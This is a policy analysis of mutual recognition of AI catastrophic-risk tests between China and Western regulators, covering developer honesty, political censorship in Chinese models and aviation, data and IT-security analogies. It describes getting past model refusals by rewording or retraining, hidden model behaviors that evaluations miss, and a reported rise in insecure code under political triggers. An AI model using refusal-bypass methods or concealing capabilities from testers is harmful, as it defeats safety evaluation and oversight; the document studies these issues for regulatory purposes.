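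The results also depend heavily on the starting values, which nobody knows for real models. If 1 percent of models were dangerous, a model that passed would have about a 0.95 percent chance of being dangerous in the top row and a 0.15 percent chance in the bottom row. If half were dangerous, the figures would be about 49 and 13 percent, and a regulator might reasonably refuse to rely on even the best test in the table.

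It is easy to overestimate h, because only honesty about dangerous models matters. Safe models pass whether or not the report is honest. Suppose a laboratory reports truthfully on every safe model and hides the problem in half of the dangerous ones. Its reports are honest 95 percent of the time, but h is 0.5, so the chance of danger after a pass is 5.8 percent instead of the 1.6 percent that an h of 0.95 would give. A long record of accurate routine reports is therefore weak evidence about how a laboratory would handle a bad result for an important company.

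### Western reasons for distrust

Independence is an obvious problem. Under TC260-003, the Hangzhou company could test its own model, and the officials who reviewed the report worked for a government that wants China's AI industry to succeed. Standards and certification also both fall under China's market regulator, which absorbed the national standards body and the certification authority in 2018, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*, a US government handbook for exporters. The guide adds that foreign businesses worry about politicized enforcement. If a leading Chinese model failed a test and senior officials wanted it released, it is hard to see who could object in public.

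Part of this criticism also applies to Western countries, since California's law and the EU's Code of Practice rely largely on developers' own evaluations. The Chinese state is also not always lenient with its companies. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, more than a billion dollars. But that case was about data, and Chinese officials may be stricter about data and political content than about a model's chemistry capabilities.

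Western critics often cite Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret. A Chinese laboratory might therefore have to hand over what it learned about a model, and might not be free to tell anyone it had done so. Defenders of the law point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect the rights of individuals and organizations, but a Chinese company would have little chance of enforcing that article against the Ministry of State Security.

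China's intelligence law is a better reason to keep Western models out of Chinese laboratories than to disbelieve Chinese reports on Chinese models. A Western developer that sent its weights to Shanghai would take on a new risk that the Chinese state could obtain them. When a Shanghai laboratory tests the Hangzhou company's model, the state gains little access that it couldn't already get from the company. The state could still use its influence to have a bad result left out of the report, with or without an intelligence law.

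A 2021 regulation on software vulnerabilities may create a more practical difficulty. Companies that supply network products must report newly discovered flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, often before they have a fix. The regulation also forbids giving unpublished flaws to foreign organizations or individuals, other than the product's supplier. It is unclear whether a method for jailbreaking a chatbot counts as such a flaw. If it does, a Chinese laboratory that found a serious one could be required to tell its government but forbidden to warn a foreign regulator.

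Microsoft suggested in 2022 that Chinese hackers' growing use of unknown software flaws was probably connected to the regulation. The EU also requires early reports. Since September 2026 its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. Because the duty covers only flaws already being exploited, it gives the authorities far fewer unused ones than the Chinese rule does. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for intelligence purposes, after an internal review.

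Limited publication makes this harder to check. The CAC doesn't publish scores or question banks, and Chinese courts have become less open. China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026) summarizes American complaints that the courts have published fewer decisions over the past five years. If a customer sued a Chinese laboratory over a false certificate, a foreign regulator might never see the judgment. The United States has also become less open, and some Chinese research groups now publish more about their tests than the US federal testing center does.

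American officials also accuse Chinese developers themselves of deception. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the FBI and two other agencies warned on 8 September about "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The agencies said Chinese companies had done this to American models aggressively and maliciously. *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'* (Gokce, 2026) reports that in July a White House official accused Moonshot of rapidly switching between ways of accessing an American model to avoid detection. If the accusation is true, it is a reason to check what Moonshot submits, but it isn't evidence that the company has falsified a safety test.

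The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds in a report on Chinese open models that their behavior and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This is a concern about the tests, since an honest laboratory, whether Chinese or American, could fail to notice a hidden behavior. Replacing the Chinese tester would not solve the problem, but better tests might.

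### Chinese reasons for distrust

Chinese officials have reason to suspect that American testing serves export controls and competition. The center that tests Chinese models is in the US Commerce Department, which also decides which chips American companies may sell to China. A finding that a Chinese model is powerful can support tighter controls, and a finding that it is insecure can discourage customers. The House committee's recommendations begin with building an American alternative to Chinese models, then turn to finding out where companies are using the Chinese ones. Chinese officials could easily conclude that the security findings are meant to support the industrial policy.

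Beijing has said something similar about the distillation warning. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless. The spokesperson described the warning as evidence of American technological hegemony and an attempt to suppress competition, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts on it. The statement is about distillation, not safety tests, but the same ministry would probably have a say in any agreement on testing.

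The suspicion also exists outside China. *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article from the German technology site The Decoder, comments that the American center probably has its own political agenda. The center had found a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an independent index showed a fairly steady one. The two measures cover different tests, so the disagreement doesn't prove bias.

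China has also objected at the WTO to the "non-technical risks" in the EU's proposed revision of its Cybersecurity Act, according to Third World Network, a research and advocacy group based in Malaysia. These risks come from a supplier's circumstances, such as the government it answers to, rather than from a defect in the product. China called the approach arbitrary and a pretext. Whether or not the EU's distrust is justified, a Chinese supplier can't overcome it with a better test report, because the distrust would remain even if the product passed every test.

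American testers can fairly reply that a motive doesn't make a result false, and that anyone can download an open Chinese model and repeat the public tests. They can add that the British institute took part in one of the evaluations, and that the American center chose its tests for DeepSeek's V4 Pro in advance. But a Chinese laboratory can check only roughly half of the claim, because it can't download the closed American models in the comparison or repeat tests that the center keeps private.

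Western regulators worry that dangerous models will pass, whereas Chinese developers worry that safe models will fail. Suppose that a biased tester fails 90 percent of dangerous models but also 20 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, it would fail 90 dangerous models and 180 safe ones, so two thirds of the models it failed would be safe. Western regulators' main protection is being able to see results that a laboratory might want to hide. Chinese developers need a way to challenge a bad result, with access to the questions and the grading.

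### Aviation safety: shared aims and slow approval

Aviation nearly isolates the effect of distrust, because regulators in China, Europe and the United States have largely the same aim of preventing airliner crashes. China also modeled its design rules for large aircraft closely on the American ones. The United States and China signed an aviation safety agreement in 2005 and added detailed procedures for approving each other's designs in 2017. The EU and China signed an agreement in May 2019. Under such agreements, an authority validates a foreign approval by checking selected points instead of repeating the whole certification.

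The Chinese aviation authority certified the C919, a passenger jet from the state manufacturer Comac, in September 2022. Airlines have flown it inside China since May 2023. HK01's *挑戰波音空巴 中國商飛C919獲歐洲試飛肯定*, a Hong Kong news report, says the head of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) estimated in 2025 that European certification would take three to six years. By comparison, Boeing's 787 received its American and European certificates on the same day in 2011.

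The known technical findings don't fully explain this. According to HK01, European pilots who flew the C919 in November 2025 judged it safe apart from some early problems. It also reported that a first round of checks on how the crew works with the aircraft found software issues that needed only small corrections. Chen (2026), in *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet*, reported in July that the flight tests were nearly finished but certification still had no clear date. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and there may be serious problems that nobody has leaked.

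Mild distrust probably explains some of the delay. EASA has worked with Boeing and the American regulator for decades, but it has little experience of Comac or of how thoroughly Chinese officials check a large jet. It can want its own pilots to fly the aircraft without suspecting anyone of lying. Trust can also fall between close partners. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the plane two days before the United States did, and EASA carried out its own review before it let the aircraft fly again.

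Bargaining may also have played a part. *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026), from the New Zealand business publication NBR, repeats a claim that Airbus deliveries in China were late because Europe was slow to approve the C919. If so, the approval has become part of a trade dispute, which better tests or more trust would not settle. Comac has reportedly never applied for an American certificate for the C919, so the lack of one is not evidence of distrust.

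European approval matters outside Europe too. In *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026), a Malaysian airline executive says Western certification would improve the C919's opportunities. Nigeria, by contrast, has considered certifying the jet without waiting for Europe. Similarly, countries without their own AI testing centers may rely on whichever foreign assessments are available, and some may accept Chinese ones long before the EU does.

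The comparison understates some of the difficulty of assessing AI. Aircraft engineers largely agree on how to test a wing, while AI testers still disagree about how to test a model's knowledge of weapons. An aircraft also builds up a service record. Chen (2026), in *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch*, reports that the jets' first deep maintenance should produce data on how well they last. A language model doesn't wear out, its developer may replace it within months, and a year of harmless conversations with students is almost no evidence of what it would do for a terrorist.

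AI should be easier to check than aircraft in another respect, because a foreign laboratory can test an open model at home, whereas EASA had to send pilots to Shanghai. A regulator can replace much of its trust in others with its own testing of these models, provided it knows what it wants to test. It would still have to trust the developer about any closed version.

### Data transfers: allies with different legal standards

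The EU and the United States have been allies for generations, yet the EU's highest court has twice struck down their arrangements for transferring personal data. European law lets companies send data freely to a country if the European Commission finds its data protection adequate. The court reads "adequate" as "essentially equivalent" to protection within the EU. This makes equivalence a legal requirement, so judges can overrule officials who accept less.

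Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought the complaints that led to both rulings. In 2015, the court struck down the Safe Harbor arrangement after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. In 2020, it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, because American law didn't limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it before an independent body.

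Different aims explain these rulings better than distrust does. American surveillance law gives priority to foreign intelligence and offers foreigners abroad fewer protections than Americans, while European law treats privacy as a fundamental right of everyone whose data it covers. In 2020 the court relied largely on the text of the American laws and on official accounts of how they worked. It didn't conclude that the American government had lied about them, and a truthful American report on these laws would have led to the same result.

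The present arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, is meant to narrow that difference. An American executive order limits surveillance, and a new Data Protection Review Court hears complaints from Europeans. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, but the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which decided both of Schrems's cases. In May 2026, Scott expected a hearing at the end of the year at the earliest (Scott, 2026, *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*).

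Distrust has meanwhile become more important. Critics worry that the original American promises may not last, even if they were true when made, because a president can revoke an executive order much more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Satish (2026), in *Third Time's the Charm?*, adds that the removal of three members of the American privacy oversight board in January 2025 left it without a quorum and disrupted its annual review of the complaint system.

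The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* increased these doubts. The Federal Trade Commission enforces companies' promises under the framework, and it may no longer be independent of the president, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, an article from Schrems's campaign group, noyb. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported in November that officials from both governments disagree that this endangers the framework. These officials helped to run the framework and have an interest in defending it, while noyb has campaigned against such arrangements for years. The Court of Justice will ultimately decide whether the framework survives.

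A European authority that recognized a whole AI regime could face a similar case. Even if its officials trusted the CAC completely, someone could argue in court that the Chinese rules didn't protect a right that European law guarantees. Mistakes can also be expensive. In January 2025, Satish explains, the General Court ordered the Commission for the first time to pay damages to a person over an unlawful transfer of data. The sum was only 400 euros, but many people could bring similar claims.

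The analogy with data protection works less well for a single test. Data protection depends on what a foreign government does in secret for as long as it holds the data, which no European laboratory can measure. Laboratories can measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, so accepting a Chinese result on that one question would not require the EU to approve of Chinese courts or surveillance.

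Commercial pressure for recognition is also much weaker. Thousands of companies depend on transatlantic data transfers, so the two governments negotiated a replacement each time the court struck down an arrangement. Chinese AI has many Western users, but most of them can already download an open model without any government recognizing its safety assessment.

### IT security: a common standard with limited recognition

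The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. More than 30 countries belong to an arrangement for recognizing each other's certificates. Some members issue certificates and accept those of others, while the rest only accept them. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports that Cyprus joined as one of these "certificate consuming" members in August 2025. A country can therefore benefit from foreign tests without first building laboratories that other countries trust.

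Even these partners limit what they recognize. The standard has seven levels of assurance, which describe how deeply an evaluator examines a product. Since 2014, members have generally had to recognize a certificate only if it is at the second level or below, or if the product meets detailed requirements that members developed together. They can also refuse a certificate for a product that will protect classified information. A likely reason for these limits is that a deeper examination depends more on the evaluator's judgment, and a mistake does more damage. Incompatible aims and strong distrust do not explain the limits as well, because members use the same standard and inspect one another's certification bodies.

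China has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard but doesn't belong to the arrangement. This suggests that a shared method isn't enough for recognition, though it doesn't show that the members turned China away. One difficulty would be the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which examines and certifies products. Western security researchers have long linked it to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Microsoft nevertheless agreed in 2003 to let the center inspect the Windows source code, apparently accepting the risk because it had a large market to gain.

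China's certification rules led to a long dispute. In August 2007, China notified the WTO of compulsory security tests for 13 kinds of information technology product. The United States objected in the WTO's *Transitional Review Mechanism Pursuant to Section 18 of the Protocol* (2008), arguing that other countries required such tests only for sensitive government and national security uses. China wanted to test ordinary commercial products as well. The dispute was partly about whether the requirement should exist, so more trust in Chinese laboratories would not have settled it.

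By October 2009 China had partly given way, postponing the rules by a year, to May 2010, and limiting them to public procurement. In the WTO's *China's Transitional Review Mechanism* (2009), the European Communities welcomed the change but said the scope still seemed wider than national security could justify. They were especially worried that the rules would reach state-owned banks, energy companies and telecommunications firms. China later confirmed that the rules applied only to purchases by government agencies, according to an American trade report in the University of Southern California's online collection.

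Distrust was part of the dispute too. Chinese encryption rules reserved certification for products made in China, and the Europeans asked for a procedure that didn't force companies to disclose confidential information. *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Chinese regulators may consider local products more secure simply because foreign governments have less influence over them. American officials apply much the same reasoning to Huawei.

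At the time, the Europeans asked China to accept more foreign test results, and the Americans asked whether foreign laboratories could test products for China's general compulsory certification. A Western government that now refuses to consider any Chinese AI test would have a weak case for making similar requests on behalf of its own developers.

China's concession did not end the wider dispute. Nearly 14 years after the original notification, the WTO (2021) still listed China's requirements for information security products among members' previously raised concerns. China also continues to test many such products. The current catalogue covers 4 kinds of critical network equipment and 34 kinds of security product, according to EU SME Centre's *Are there other certification/license requirements for IT products?*, a guide for European companies. But the 2009 compromise reduced the number of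 companies affected because the two sides narrowed the purpose of the rule, without either trusting the other's laboratories.

IT security is closer to AI than aviation is, because software changes constantly and a certificate covers only a particular version. But a firewall is still easier to evaluate than an AI model. The manufacturer states what the firewall should do, and an engineer can read the code to see how it works. The Hangzhou company can't identify the part of its model that contains information about nerve agents, and it may not know everything the model can do. An evaluator can often publish a firewall's requirements and the main findings safely, but a full report on a dangerous AI capability could help an attacker, so the regulator may have to accept a result without seeing all the evidence.

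## Whether catastrophic-risk tests can be separated from content tests

Catastrophic-risk tests can mostly be separated from content tests, because a laboratory can test what a model knows about dangerous viruses without asking it political questions. The laboratory would need a new test, though, because the filing tests don't measure what a model can do. Separating the two inside the model is harder, because political training can make a model refuse ordinary requests, and one disputed study suggests that it can also make a model write worse code. Foreign laboratories can investigate much of this themselves when a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights.

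### What a chatbot will say and what a model can do

Suppose a tester sends the Hangzhou company's chatbot 100 requests for help with growing a dangerous virus, and the chatbot refuses them all. A filter may have blocked the requests before they reached the model, the company may have trained the model to refuse, or the model may lack the virology knowledge to help. The filing test bypasses the filter, but it can't distinguish a model trained to refuse from one that lacks this knowledge.

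A dangerous-capability test is designed to distinguish a model that can't help with a dangerous task from one that refuses to. Testers use a version of the model with few or no safeguards, give it suitable tools and several attempts, and set problems that experts can grade. In biology, the model might have to work out why a laboratory experiment failed. The questions can be harmless, as long as the skills needed to answer them would also help someone make a weapon.

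Refusals affect the score in a simple way. If a model could answer a share *a* of the questions correctly, but refuses a share *r* of them at random, its score will be:

a × (1 − r)

A model that could answer 60 percent of the questions but refuses half of them scores 30 percent. If it refuses all of them, it scores zero, the same as a model that could answer only 5 percent and also refuses everything. Both models have perfect refusal scores, but if someone then removes the refusals, only the first would be much help in a laboratory.

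The formula also implies that leftover refusals in a capability test make a model look weaker than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that readers often can't tell whether a low score comes from a weak model, a test run with too little effort, or safeguards the testers didn't try to bypass. It recommends testing models both with and without safeguards.

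Political requests provide a real example of the gap between ability and behavior. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint covering ten models, found that Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. When asked in Chinese only to classify such requests, three of the four Chinese models completed the task. They correctly recognized 95 percent of the criticism as involving no organizing, so they could tell criticism from mobilization even though they often refused to help with either.

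A refusal can also be easy to get around. In preliminary results from the same study, Chinese models answered about three quarters of the political requests they had first refused in English once the requests were reworded. Across all the models, how often a model refused was essentially unrelated to how well its refusals held up against rewording. Requests about viruses may be different, because developers may guard against them more carefully, but a tester would have to check.

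### What a separable report would contain

A regulator that kept only the weapons answers from the filing results would have very little evidence. If the sample happened to include 20 weapons questions and the model refused them all, its true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

It would be better to have a separate report for each hazard, with at least the following information:

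| Item | What the report should state | Why a foreign regulator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version tested and how it differs from the one on sale | A later version may be more capable |
| Access | Whether the tester had the weights or only the public service, and which safeguards were on | Refusals can hide ability |
| Language | The language of the questions and answers | Refusals and ability can both vary by language |
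| Tools | Search, code execution and any specialized software | A model with a search engine can find what it doesn't know |
| Effort | Prompts, number of attempts, time, cost and any further training | A low score after an hour's work means little |
| Results | Scores for this hazard alone, with the question format, grading method and human scores | A score is hard to interpret without a comparison |
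| Uncertainty | Number of questions and runs, and the margin of error | A small test can miss a real difference |

The report shouldn't combine these results with those for other hazards, or combine ability and safeguards in one number.

Most of these items are in the STREAM standard, although its summary checklist doesn't mention language. That omission is reasonable for an American company reporting to English-speaking readers, but serious for a Chinese model sold in Germany. STREAM also deals sensibly with details that could help an attacker if published. The developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, which confirms in the public report that it has seen them.

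Western developers don't meet this standard either. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. None of the three fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and none identified evidence that would overturn its conclusions. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the gaps are understandable. But a European regulator that required everything in the table from Chinese developers would be requiring more than the best Western reports provided in spring 2025.

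The missing details can change the conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. The test's designers later ran a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. A regulator who saw only the first result would have thought o3 was no better at virology than o1.

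The Gemini report had a different gap, because it compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test, the humans had taken the harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

Small tests are a problem in the West too. The Claude report included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with 33 questions. If a model gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so a Chinese model scoring 45 percent and an American one scoring 55 percent could easily be equally capable.

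### Political refusals in Chinese models

Separate tests would be of limited use if political control were built so deeply into Chinese models that it distorted everything else they did. Several studies have measured how strong this control is and how far it spreads.

The main peer-reviewed comparison is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 percent (ChatGLM) and 60 percent (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time.

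The Chinese models also gave more answers that were completely wrong, up to about 22 percent for DeepSeek, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A tester who counted only refusals would miss an invented answer like this.

Pan and Xu also considered explanations other than regulation. If Chinese training data fully explained the refusals, the language of the question should make a large difference. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse or more cautious in general.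 ChatGLM, which refused least often of the four Chinese models, was released before the Interim Measures took effect. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves that regulation caused the refusals.

Most of the models in the earlier study date from 2023, but Liu and colleagues tested newer ones, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. Their main experiment was also better designed, because they wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused the English requests.

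| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, wrote a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to write one for Chinese cities. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organizing people, even in support of the government. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of setting a request in China was about 42 points smaller, partly because the models more often gave evasive answers instead of refusing.

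The American models also refused more when the setting was China, so this kind of political sensitivity isn't unique to Chinese developers. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of bias from Chinese censorship in every model it evaluated. Fortune (2026) reports on research suggesting that Chinese state influence can reach Western models through their training data, though the research doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated them.

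Two smaller studies are consistent with the larger ones. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), all six Chinese models failed a ten-point test on Taiwan's sovereignty, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero in both Chinese and English. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found patterns of activity in Qwen3-8B linked to particular Party narratives. When the researchers strengthened these patterns and asked the model what was on its mind, it began producing those narratives without being asked about them. Weakening the patterns had no clear effect, so finding them does not guarantee that they can be switched off.

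None of this shows how a model will respond to a request about malware. Liu and colleagues did compare political requests with other harmful ones of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for political requests. With so few models, that difference could easily be chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two American models. A regulator therefore can't infer a model's chemical or cyber safeguards from its political refusals.

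### Removing political refusals without removing ability

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied DeepSeek-R1 in more detail. They collected 10,030 prompts that R1 answered with a refusal or a stock pro-government statement, after discarding any that one of three American models flagged as harmful. They chose the prompts because R1 censored them, so its rate of 100 percent says nothing about how often it censors ordinary questions. The comparison with related models is more informative:

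| Model | Relation to R1 | Share of the 10,030 prompts censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Original | 100% (by selection) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General model that contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
| Six smaller R1 models | Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 samples | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| R1-1776 | R1 after further training by the American company Perplexity | 0% |

The six smaller models learned much of R1's skill at mathematics and coding but almost none of its political refusals, so the skills and the refusals were separable, at least in this case. However, the count covers only refusals and stock answers, so it would miss subtly slanted answers.

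The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, training a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With all 30, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores hardly changed. But the censorship spread to other political topics, and the model more often skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions. A developer can apparently add political control with few examples and little loss of ability, but may not be able to confine it to the intended topics.

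Perplexity removed R1's censorship by retraining it on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. According to the company's own tests, the new model, R1-1776, reasoned as well as the original. Naseh and colleagues, however, found a simple way to make the original R1 answer about 98 percent of the prompts, and used two OpenAI models to compare the accuracy of its answers with R1-1776's. One rated the original's answers more accurate 58 percent of the time, and the other 62.5 percent.

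This is mostly encouraging for capability testers. If someone can train away a model's political refusals without damaging its reasoning, a laboratory can probably remove refusals about chemistry in a similar way and then measure the model's capability in that area. But R1-1776 is a single case, and its results on political questions don't show whether the retraining also weakened R1's safeguards against weapons requests.

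### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

The best-known evidence that political control may affect safety in other areas comes from CrowdStrike, an American security company. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote code for 50 tasks, such as connecting to a database. The researchers varied what they told the model about its customer in ways that should have made no difference to the code. The customer might be a financial institution, or a financial institution based in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 such variations, producing 30,250 answers per model.

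When the prompt had no added description, 19 percent of R1's code was vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 percent, a relative increase of about 43 percent, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

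R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases. CrowdStrike could read the model's reasoning and found that R1 often planned the task in detail before refusing. The researchers had run the published weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

CrowdStrike's researchers think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. They suggest the cause was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behavior changes how it acts elsewhere. Training in the Party's values may have taught R1 to associate certain groups with bad things, so that it behaved badly when those groups came up. The researchers say they lack the information to confirm this. VentureBeat was much less cautious and wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese rules.

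The result should be treated with caution, partly because CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits when customers worry about insecure code. It also used a language model to grade the answers and compared only 85 of the grades with a human's, which agreed 91 percent of the time. If the grading model was shown that a website was for Uyghurs, its own associations might have affected the grade.

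The headline figure of 27.2 percent is also less reliable than the total of 30,250 answers suggests. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each variation, and 68 of 250 is exactly 27.2 percent. If the figure comes from a single variation, the difference from the baseline is about 20 extra vulnerable programs. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 percent of the time, so three or four of the 120 comparisons with the baseline should show one by chance. The findings on Tibet, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs would be stronger if CrowdStrike combined many variations for each, but it doesn't explain how it accounted for the number of comparisons.

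The only independent check that has surfaced did not find the effect. A forum post by gersonkroiz, *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes several attempts. One used two of the sensitive descriptions and a neutral one on 20 tasks, with five answers to each. Another replaced the language-model grader with software that analyzes code for flaws. Neither showed a noticeable difference.

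This doesn't refute CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per description, an experiment would detect a rise from 19 to 27 percent only a little more than a quarter of the time. About 85 percent of R1's code counted as vulnerable even without a sensitive description, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz also says that the team had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design. A larger replication with CrowdStrike's own tasks and grading instructions would provide much stronger evidence.

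Even if the effect is real, Chinese political training may not be the cause. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that CrowdStrike found nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State. A model can have bad associations with a terrorist group without Chinese censorship. CrowdStrike also saw similar and often larger effects in a smaller R1 model built on Llama, and Naseh and colleagues found almost no political refusals in that model. So either the smaller model inherited R1's associations without its refusals, or the insecure code has some other cause.

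Political restrictions on a model can also distort a catastrophic-risk test. Suppose a laboratory measures a Chinese model's hacking ability with a simulated attack on a power company in Taipei. The model may refuse or perform badly for political reasons, and the laboratory may conclude that it can't hack. To check for this, the laboratory could set the same exercise in a fictional country and then in a few real ones. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, fictional and foreign settings gave nearly the same refusal rates. A large difference between the Taipei and fictional versions would therefore justify a closer look before the laboratory reports a score.

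### What foreigners can test without recognizing anything

A Western laboratory can test an open Chinese model without recognizing any Chinese assessment, as CAISI and the British institute have done. The laboratory can keep its questions secret from the developer and spend as long as it likes drawing out the model's abilities. It can also retrain the model to stop refusing, as Perplexity did, or read its reasoning, as CrowdStrike did. The downloaded copy doesn't change, so another laboratory can repeat the test on the same model a year later.

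This evidence is strongest when a test finds a dangerous capability. If a laboratory gets a model to complete a serious cyberattack exercise, the model can do it, whatever the developer or the CAC says. A laboratory's failure to get that result is weaker evidence that the model can't do it, because someone with better tools or more patience might succeed.

Foreign testers can use a closed model only through the developer's service. In the classification task described earlier, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao refused even to label 62 of 432 items, all about organizing people in China. Without the weights, a tester can't retrain such a model to see how it would answer if it didn't refuse. Pan and Xu add that Chinese services can end a conversation and may suspend an account after repeated blocked questions, which would make a long test of dangerous abilities difficult. The developer can also see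 the questions and could train on them before the next test.

Nor can outsiders test a model that a company uses only internally, and they may not even know that it exists.

Timing is also a problem with open models. A foreign laboratory can usually start testing only on the day of release, when anyone else can also download the model. If it discovers two weeks later that the model gives expert help with a pathogen, it can only warn governments and hosting companies. Only the developer, or a tester given early access, can find the problem before release.

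A foreign laboratory also learns little about the safeguards on the developer's own service by testing the weights. The Hangzhou company may block dangerous requests with a separate filter, watch for suspicious accounts and report them to the police. The laboratory can send requests to the service and see which ones get through, but it can't tell whether the company's staff read the alerts about suspicious accounts. To find out, it would need the company's records or a report it trusted from a Chinese assessor who had examined them.

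## How recognition limited to catastrophic risk could work

China and a Western government could agree on a short list of severe hazards, test the same models for them and accept each other's results one hazard at a time. Each would keep its own rules on what a chatbot may say. Chinese and Western scientists have drafted a possible list, and a network of government testing institutes has practiced joint tests without China. The United States and China opened a new dialogue on AI risks in September 2026, and American officials expect to compare ways of testing models. Neither government is known to have proposed accepting the other's results.

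### Six steps

Suppose the EU's AI Office wants to know whether the Hangzhou company's newest model could carry out a cyberattack. The model is closed, so the AI Office can't download it, but a laboratory in Shanghai has tested it. Before the AI Office could reasonably rely on that laboratory, the two sides would have to get through something like these steps:

| Step | What the sides exchange | What stays secret | What would stop the process |
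|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the hazards | Definitions in both languages, with examples | Each government's threat assessments | One side insists on a hazard the other considers political |
| 2. Agree on test methods | Protocols, grading rules, harmless sample questions | The questions in the real test | Nobody can describe the method without teaching the hazard |
| 3. Test the same models | Model versions and test settings | Closed weights, successful attacks | A developer or government refuses access |
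| 4. Compare results | Scores, margins of error, records of effort | Dangerous answers | A large gap remains after repeat tests |
| 5. Accept named results | A list of laboratories, hazards, model versions and uses | Each regulator's other evidence about the model | The result has no legal or practical use |
| 6. Retest and withdraw | Notice of new versions, incidents and failed retests | Which results a side will recheck | One side blocks a retest or hides an incident |

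Content rules would not change. The Hangzhou company would still have to file its chatbot with the CAC, and a good cyber result would not help it pass the questions on subversion. American officials could keep measuring agreement with Party narratives, as long as they kept those scores out of the joint reports.

### Agreeing on the hazards

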